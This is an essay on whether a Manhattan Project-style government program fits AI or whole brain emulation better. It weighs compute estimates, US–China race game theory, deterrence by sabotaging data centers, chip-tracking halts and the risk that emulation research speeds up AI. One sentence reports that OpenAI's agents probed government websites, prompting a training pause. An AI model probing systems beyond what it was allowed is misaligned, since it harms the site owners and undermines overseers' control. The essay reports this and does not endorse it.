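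STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House site now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. But the term covers all AI, and the same site promotes AI lessons for schoolchildren and a national student competition, so the slogan is not a commitment to build a machine smarter than people.

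On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which sounds like the project Aschenbrenner had predicted. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. The Manhattan Project's leaders held no comparable consultation.

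The task force's early work has been about supervision. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 its members met six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that had signed an accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so officials want speed, but they are relying on companies to provide it.

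| Proposal or program | Intended product | Who runs it | Manhattan-style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project (2024) | AI far beyond human ability | Government and companies together | Yes, but nobody has started it |
| Commission's recommendation (2024) | AGI | Not stated | Partly, and nobody has started it |
| "Manhattan Project 2" (2025) | Mainly data centers | Companies, some on federal land | No |
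| Genesis Mission (2025) | AI tools for many sciences | Energy Department with other agencies | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | Policy advice and coordination | Task force under the intelligence director | No |

A secret program is also possible in principle, since the Manhattan Project was secret. But a program today would be much harder to hide because of the electricity it would need.

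### How much a national project could add

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated the size of a possible national project in a 2025 essay, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* It based the estimate on peak annual spending in earlier programs, which it put at 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for Apollo. Apollo's share would be about $244 billion a year today. Epoch estimated that a project with this budget could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027.

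An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision used in training. In 100 days, 27 million of them would perform about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

Epoch had found that the computing power used for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, even without a national project, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be about 800 to 2,300 times the size of GPT-4's, and companies would reach 10,000 times its size between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. A national project would therefore reach that size one or two years sooner, with a run 4 to 13 times larger than the trend implies for the end of 2027.

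The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch didn't think this would stop a determined government, but a project of that size would be obvious to anyone with satellite images.

Epoch estimated the size of a training run, but nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce AGI. Money speeds up the chip part of the work well because that part can be done in parallel. If AGI also requires a new idea, as the hydrogen bomb did, a training run might show only that the existing method is not enough. Learning this a year or two early would be useful, but it would not be enough to win a race to AGI.

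Private companies have already outspent the Manhattan Project as a share of GDP, the measure Epoch used. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent around $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, or about 1.3 percent of American GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project. Some of that money went to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad, so the share spent on AI in the United States is lower, though probably still above 0.4 percent. In 1942, by contrast, no company would have built a uranium plant with its own money.

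A government might contribute more by pooling chips than by buying them. If five companies owned equal numbers of chips, pooling them would allow a training run five times larger than one company could do alone, without new purchases. But competing companies now try different methods, as the Manhattan Project did to enrich uranium, and a single giant run would commit most of the chips to one method.

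### Whether racing would make the country safer

Some critics want a national effort but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argued for a program more like Apollo in a 2025 commentary for RAND, a policy research organization. The moon program was civilian, and voters could follow its progress and Congress could argue about its cost. Almost nobody outside the bomb project could question its aims until it was over. An AI program will affect jobs, schools and policing as well as defense, so the public has a stronger claim to a say in its decisions.

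The best argument for secrecy is Aschenbrenner's concern about theft, because anyone with enough chips could use a stolen AI model, as they could a stolen emulation. But a program could keep its models secret and still debate its goals and budget in public. The harder problem is that an Apollo program for AI would need a goal as easy to check as a moon landing, such as a system that designs a drug which then passes its trials. The commission's definition of AGI doesn't provide such a goal.

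Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more basic objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing a mistake. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or even go to war before it finished. Racing developers would also have less time to make sure they could control the system. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would hold enough power to threaten American democracy.

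They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that neither race but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose the outcomes have these values for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 7 | 3 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 3, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If each government is fairly confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to race. Anything that builds this confidence, such as inspections, makes restraint easier.

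The result depends on the value of 7 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be worth 9*p* + 3, which is more than 10*p* for any probability *p*. The United States should then race even if it trusted China completely. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think that winning alone would be worth less than mutual restraint. Someone who expects that superintelligence would be easy to control and that a victorious American government would use it well will value winning alone much more highly and reject their conclusion.

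Others accept the numbers but doubt *p* could ever be high enough. Inspectors could find a data center that uses gigawatts of power, but would have much more trouble detecting a small team with a better algorithm. An advocate of racing can also drop the assumption that AI will be decisive and aim only for a useful lead in weapons and industry. This avoids the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, but removes most of the reason for a crash program, because a useful lead doesn't justify accepting almost any expense or risk to be first.

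In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a similar military danger. They thought it unrealistic to expect China to wait while the United States built a superweapon at a site everyone could see. They predicted that states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage such projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centers. In the 1940s Germany and Japan never attacked Oak Ridge or Hanford to stop the bomb, because they didn't know what the plants were for. An AI program whose purpose was announced in a report to Congress would not have that protection.

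In September 2026 the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons criticized comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The two technologies differ in ways that affect policy. The bomb had mainly one use, and governments controlled the nuclear material from the beginning, while companies sell AI to hundreds of millions of people for many kinds of work. Calling AI development a Manhattan Project also encourages officials to look for a single moment of victory, when the advantage may come from years of putting the technology to use. The commission's own research on Chinese factories also supports this view.

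Nuclear history can still be useful to people who oppose an AI race. Inspectors have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by tracking enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted. Advanced chips are similar in some ways, since only a few factories make them and a large training run needs many of them. An agreement to slow AI development could therefore rely on tracking chips. The comparison fails once someone has trained a powerful model, because running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

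## Whether emulation fits such a program better or worse than AI

Most people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want the government to speed up work that companies are already doing. A Manhattan Project for emulation would start with a few hundred specialists and no company expecting to sell the result soon. AI and emulation both differ from the fission bomb, but mostly in different ways.

| | Fission bomb (end of 1942) | AI (end of 2026) | Emulation (end of 2026) |
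|---|---|---|---|
| Defined end product | Yes, a weapon | No agreed definition of AGI | Easy to describe, but no agreed test |
| Settled method | Mostly | A method that keeps improving, with no proof that it leads to AGI | No, even for a worm |
| Useful intermediate results | No | Yes, and customers pay for them | Yes, mainly for scientists |
| Response to money | Strong, because most of the cost was plants | Strong for computing power | Strong for scanning, weak for learning how neurons behave |
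| Need for a state | Yes | Little, at least for money | Yes, beyond small grants |
| Rival to race | Germany, wrongly | China | None |

The success of a crash program depends mostly on the method and on what money can speed up. A government's reason to pay for one depends more on whether somebody else would do the work anyway and how much a rival would gain by finishing first. The bomb was a good candidate by both tests in 1942. A crash program would probably speed up AI, but AI doesn't obviously need one. Emulation does need public money, though it might respond badly to very large amounts.

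AI and emulation both give useful results along the way, so neither is a decisive artifact as clearly as the bomb was.

### The case that emulation fits better

An emulation program could state its goal in a sentence: a computer model of a particular animal or person that remembers what the original learned and can go on learning. AGI is harder to pin down. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give an example from a survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. (Language models wrote most of the draft of this RAND report, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

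The managers of a national AGI project might disagree about whether they had finished, because AI's recent successes haven't settled the definition of AGI. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory, but the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

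Emulation's advantage here is smaller than it looks, because neuroscientists have no agreed test of whether a copy is faithful. A government could also avoid the problem with AGI by giving an AI program a narrower goal.

Emulation does have good intermediate milestones. Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's tracing software together make a complete map of the mouse brain feasible in about five years for $100 million. Congress could fund that, and five years later anyone could check whether the map existed. Scanning would also suit a Manhattan-style organization because most of the work can be done in parallel.

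The best argument for a public emulation program is that hardly anyone else is paying for one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and estimates that $1 billion would be 10 to 50 times current annual spending. By contrast, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, or about $1 billion every twelve hours.

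Private investors do fund work on the brain. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion of publicly reported financing for 31 companies that make brain implants and related devices. Neuralink accounts for $1.24 billion of that, and Science Corporation announced a $400 million round in November 2026. These companies have patients to treat and regulators who can approve their devices.

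Investors also pay for brain research that might improve AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of AI safety, reports in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that the company Flourish has $500 million to spend. One of its neuroscientists described the aim as finding the brain's "core algorithm". Benson-Tilsen says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. A much smaller company, The Biological Computing Co. (2026), announced $25 million of seed funding to connect living neurons to AI models, partly to find principles for new AI designs.

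Investors will fund neuroscience when they expect a treatment or a better AI system from it, but they mostly ignore emulation. One plausible reason is that the early results would be public knowledge. If a laboratory found out which details a fly model needs, every other laboratory could use the answer, so no company would earn back the cost. Governments fund basic science for this reason. Another plausible reason is that the final product may not be worth its price, since the first emulated worker would cost many times as much as a human one, and a government subsidy wouldn't solve that problem.

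Both are probably true, which supports spending much more on the early research but not an immediate crash program. The field also couldn't usefully spend a Manhattan-sized budget. Giving each of the world's 500 or so specialists $1 million a year would take only $500 million a year. A tenfold increase in the field's budget would probably help a lot, but a thousandfold increase would mostly buy equipment before anyone knew what to measure with it.

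### The case that AI fits better

AI developers have a method that has kept improving as they spent more on it. Sarma and colleagues, who are cautious about most forecasts of AGI, think trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. They add that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, have held with some regularity.

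Results from autumn 2026 mostly fit this picture. On Epoch AI's combined index of general capability, the leading model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, close to the trend of the previous two years. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026. Better algorithms and training data contributed to these gains, so the gains can't be attributed to computing power alone. But an official deciding whether to continue an AI program would have new evidence of progress every few months.

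This evidence differs from what Groves had because Fermi's *k* had a known target, while nobody knows what score on any test would mean that AGI had arrived. Tests also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach that point within two years of release. Even so, emulation has no comparable record of larger budgets regularly producing better brain models.

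A government could therefore probably speed up AI only a little, because companies are already spending so heavily on it. In the Epoch AI essay *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) found that a project with the same share of GDP as Apollo would buy roughly the chips that companies were going to buy anyway.

Most of the gain would come from pooling those chips, which Berg and Ho think would speed up the schedule by about a year. Since then, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 has reached about three times the yearly cost of such a project.

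AI development has serial steps too. Before a very large training run, developers run smaller ones to find out what will go wrong, and each takes time. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than its developers expected. A national project that tried to jump several sizes at once would face the same problem.

The last advantage of AI is political. A president can point to Chinese models when asking Congress for money, whereas no foreign emulation program is nearly as visible.

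On the whole, AI fits the Manhattan Project's way of working better, but emulation is the better use of the next public dollar. If a government had $100 billion and wanted a visible result within three years, AI would be the more sensible choice. Emulation would be better if the government had $100 million and wanted to make something happen that otherwise wouldn't, provided that doing so was a good idea.

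### Whether brain research would lead to AI first

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that pushing emulation might not be a good idea. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how neurons and synapses process information, and an AI developer could use part of that knowledge long before anyone knew enough to copy a whole brain. The result, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, would use some of the brain's methods without being a copy of any person, so nobody could assume that it had human values. He thought it might be more dangerous than AI that engineers design from principles they understand, because its makers could copy parts that worked without knowing why.

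He also worried that emulated people would go on to build advanced AI. A world that got emulation first might then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. He didn't reject the idea completely. He thought it would appeal most to someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, wasn't too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time in any case.

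Whether human emulation and AGI would arrive at about the same time depends on whose forecast of AI is right. Schons's guess of a human emulation by the late 2040s is close to the 2047 median in the survey of AI researchers. But Sarma and colleagues also report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those leaders are even roughly right, AGI would arrive long before emulation.

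Benson-Tilsen turns Bostrom's worry into a case against nearly all emulation research. He thinks a finished emulation of a person would be very valuable, because it might help prevent a catastrophe from AI, but he objects to the research needed to get there. A brain has many kinds of cells, and processes that run over milliseconds, hours or weeks, and some will be much harder to copy than others. Researchers will therefore spend a long time able to copy some of what makes a brain intelligent but not all of it. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial emulation in his sense.

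AI companies could take pieces of an emulation and train them further. If a laboratory emulated a mouse, for example, someone else could copy the model of its cortex, make it many times larger and train it on useful tasks. The result wouldn't be a mouse or a person, and might be a more capable AI than any before it. Researchers who used machine learning to fill gaps in their emulation would show AI companies how to do this. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, and that only solving nearly all of them would be good.

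If he is right, a crash program is a particularly bad idea. Large programs often stop partway because costs rise or governments change their minds. The European Union's Human Brain Project abandoned its original goal within two years. A government that canceled an emulation program halfway would have funded only the harmful part of the work.

Benson-Tilsen thinks it is highly implausible that a secret project modeled on the Manhattan Project could go all the way to a human emulation, because the work is too large and would take too many years. The Manhattan Project had to keep its secrets for about three years and still lost some to Soviet spies, while an emulation program might have to keep its secrets for decades.

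One reply is that brain research has contributed little to AI so far. The memo traces only two of the main advances in modern AI directly to neuroscience, both of them early: the idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks that improved image recognition. Most later advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, had no meaningful input from neuroscience. The memo's guess is that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress. If $100 million is about 7 percent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, then spending it on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 of a year, or about 0.8 days.

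That effect is small, but a crash program would spend a hundred times as much. If the effect grew in proportion, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about two and a half months, or about a year on the author's high estimate. Both figures are probably too high, since each additional dollar would have less effect and much of the money would go to microscopes. But the author's conclusion that the effect is negligible may not hold for a program of Manhattan size.

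Benson-Tilsen explains the historical evidence differently. He thinks AI developers have taken little from the brain because neuroscientists haven't yet had much to offer. A successful emulation program would change that.

In the discussion below his essay, a commenter argued that the question is moot because AI companies are improving their systems without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument undermines the reason for wanting an emulation. Its supporters assume that a human brain can do something important that AI can't. If so, researchers will have to put that ability into a computer before they finish the emulation, and others can copy it then. If AI can already do everything that matters, an emulation won't help much.

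This is a strong reply to people who want emulation for AI safety. It is weaker against people who want to test drugs or understand memory, because they don't need emulation to be better than AI. They would still create the risk that Benson-Tilsen describes.

Another commenter, an advocate of mapping brains, agreed with Benson-Tilsen about emulation but not about maps. The commenter thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that thousands of small studies have already examined. A map of the whole brain would therefore add little that AI developers could use, because it would show what an animal had learned but not how it learns. A map might help a great deal with the part of the brain that produces innate drives, such as the need for company. That part consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterize only about ten more of them each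 year. Knowing how these groups work might show how to give an AI humane motives.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that his argument isn't mainly about mapping, since a map alone wouldn't produce an emulation, and he says he believes a little in the case for mapping. This is useful to a government because mapping is also the part of emulation that benefits most from more funding. A large mapping program would be the least disputed thing to fund, though it wouldn't be a Manhattan Project for emulation.

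He also allows that a crash project for emulation could make sense on some views of the strategic situation, even if the rest of his argument is correct. He describes a few other exceptions:

- A group such as Flourish might already have worked out the dangerous brain algorithms without yet having built a dangerous AI. An emulation program could then add little harmful knowledge, and it might be worth racing to fill in the human connectome and whatever else was missing.
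- A model of only the brain's electrical activity, which couldn't learn, might turn out to be both easy and useful. He doubts it would be useful, because a copy that stays accurate for only a minute would be about as helpful as a modern language model.
- Partial emulations might be much harder for AI developers to use than he expects.

The exception about a rival group resembles the bomb most closely, because it depends on evidence that somebody else is close to succeeding. It would also be the hardest to act on, because Flourish has no obligation to announce that it has found a dangerous algorithm. A government might learn of the discovery too late, or imagine one that hadn't happened, as Compton imagined the German bomb.

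### Whether AI would arrive first and do the work

The memo on emulation and the AI transition makes a different argument against early spending. AGI will probably come before emulation, and AI systems will be able to do most of the thinking that emulation requires. Work that takes human researchers decades might then take a year or so, and most of what the researchers had done before AGI would no longer matter.

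In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. But a program that planned to finish in the 2040s could reasonably expect much better help from AI before it ended.

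The memo contains a rough estimate of what early spending would achieve. It concerns $100 million spent before AGI, and it multiplies four guesses:

1. The spending would make emulations available about 0.3 months sooner after AGI. The author assumes that the whole field's work before AGI would save only half a month to three months, and that $100 million would be a modest share of it.
2. Nine days matter only if governments have halted further AI development and the halt would collapse in exactly those days. The chance of that is at most about 0.9 percent, if building emulations takes a year, and the author uses 0.3 percent.
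3. There is about a 1 percent chance of a world in which emulations are useful for safety and governments do agree on such a halt.
4. In that world, having emulations in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying these gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in a million. At that rate, $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points. The estimate falls quickly as spending rises:

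| Spending before AGI | Emulation arrives sooner by | Fall in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 0.015 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.003 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.0005 |

The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending on these grounds, but not $1 billion. This standard is demanding, since a three-in-a-million reduction in the chance that everyone dies would save about 1,000 Americans on average, at about $100,000 each, and American regulators routinely accept rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. The author seems to be comparing emulation with other ways of reducing the risk from AI, which may be much cheaper.

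However, the calculation leaves out the harm that Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen worry about. By the memo's figures, the same $100 million would also bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. If each extra year of preparation lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would outweigh the three-in-a-million gain from the spending. Many people who worry about AI think a year of preparation would lower the risk by far more than that. For them, even the memo's small estimate of the acceleration supports Benson-Tilsen's conclusion.

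The most important guess is the 1 percent chance of a world where emulations help and governments stop AI. The author keeps it low for several reasons. Scanning would destroy the volunteer's brain, and a slightly inaccurate copy might behave like someone who was drunk or mentally ill. Even a perfect copy would be under extraordinary pressure, and people might not trust it more than an AI system that its developers had spent years testing. Schons, who took up emulation mainly because of the risks from AI, has also become less sure that it would help, given how fast AI is advancing.

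Some early work may be worth doing even if AI arrives first, because AI systems can't make human neurons mature faster or shorten the weeks that slow changes in a synapse take. Data collected now would still be useful. The memo accepts this but predicts that early work would save little time, because nobody knows yet which data will matter.

A more basic reply is that AGI might arrive later than expected. If it came in the 2060s, emulation work in the 2030s would have decades to produce results, and it would be useful for medicine regardless of AI. The memo's estimate doesn't apply to that case, since it counts only safety benefits in the period around AGI. A government could accept the estimate and still fund a mouse connectome as ordinary science.

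### What a long halt to AI would change

The memo's figure depends on a halt to AI development, and in 2026 people who run AI companies began to talk about slowing down. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The same month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, and President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

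None of this amounts to a long halt. Even if the companies slowed by half, AI would probably still reach most of its milestones before the late 2040s. The case for emulation changes only if governments stop the most advanced AI work for many years, and the effect would depend heavily on when they did.

The memo describes a halt that begins after AGI exists, in which governments would let existing AI systems help with emulation but forbid anyone to build better ones. Emulation might then take about a year, and money spent in advance would save days. If a halt began now, human researchers would have to do the work with narrower tools such as tracing software, and the halt would have to last well over a decade.

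In the earlier illustration, the serial steps take 12 years, and a program with $1 billion of microscopes takes 16. If such a halt has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts 16 years is 44 percent. With $4 billion of microscopes, the program would take 13 years, and the chance rises to 51 percent. With $16 billion, it would take 12 years and three months, and the chance is about 53 percent. The extra $3 billion raises the chance by seven percentage points, much more than the fraction of a point in the memo, and the next $12 billion raises it by only two.

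A long halt would therefore justify spending faster than is efficient, but only up to a point. The government could also wait to buy most of the microscopes until the halt was in force, because it wouldn't need them until the serial research was nearly finished.

A halt would also create new problems for the program. An agreement that limited AI by tracking chips would limit emulation too, since one emulated person would need roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to make sure that a data center running emulations wasn't secretly training an AI. Chip design might help a little. According to the memo, brain models can't use the special circuits that make an H100 so fast at training AI, so governments could permit only chips without them. But an H100 using only its ordinary circuits could still train an AI at around an eighth of its normal speed.

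Benson-Tilsen expects a worse problem, which is that emulation research is itself AGI research. He was answering a commenter on his essay who suggested that once governments had banned AGI research, funding emulation would be the safest thing to do next. Such a ban is hard to maintain partly because people need few chips to develop new ideas, and inspectors can't easily find this work. An emulation program would be a legal, well-funded source of such ideas. The commenter thought an AI based on a chimpanzee's brain would at least be more likely to share human values than one companies built by scaling up today's models. Benson-Tilsen replied that the makers of the emulation wouldn't control what other people did with it.

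His objection applies least to scanning and most to research on how synapses change with experience, because an AI developer would gain most from knowing how brains learn. That research is also the slowest part of emulation, so a government that wanted an emulation before a halt collapsed would have to begin with it.
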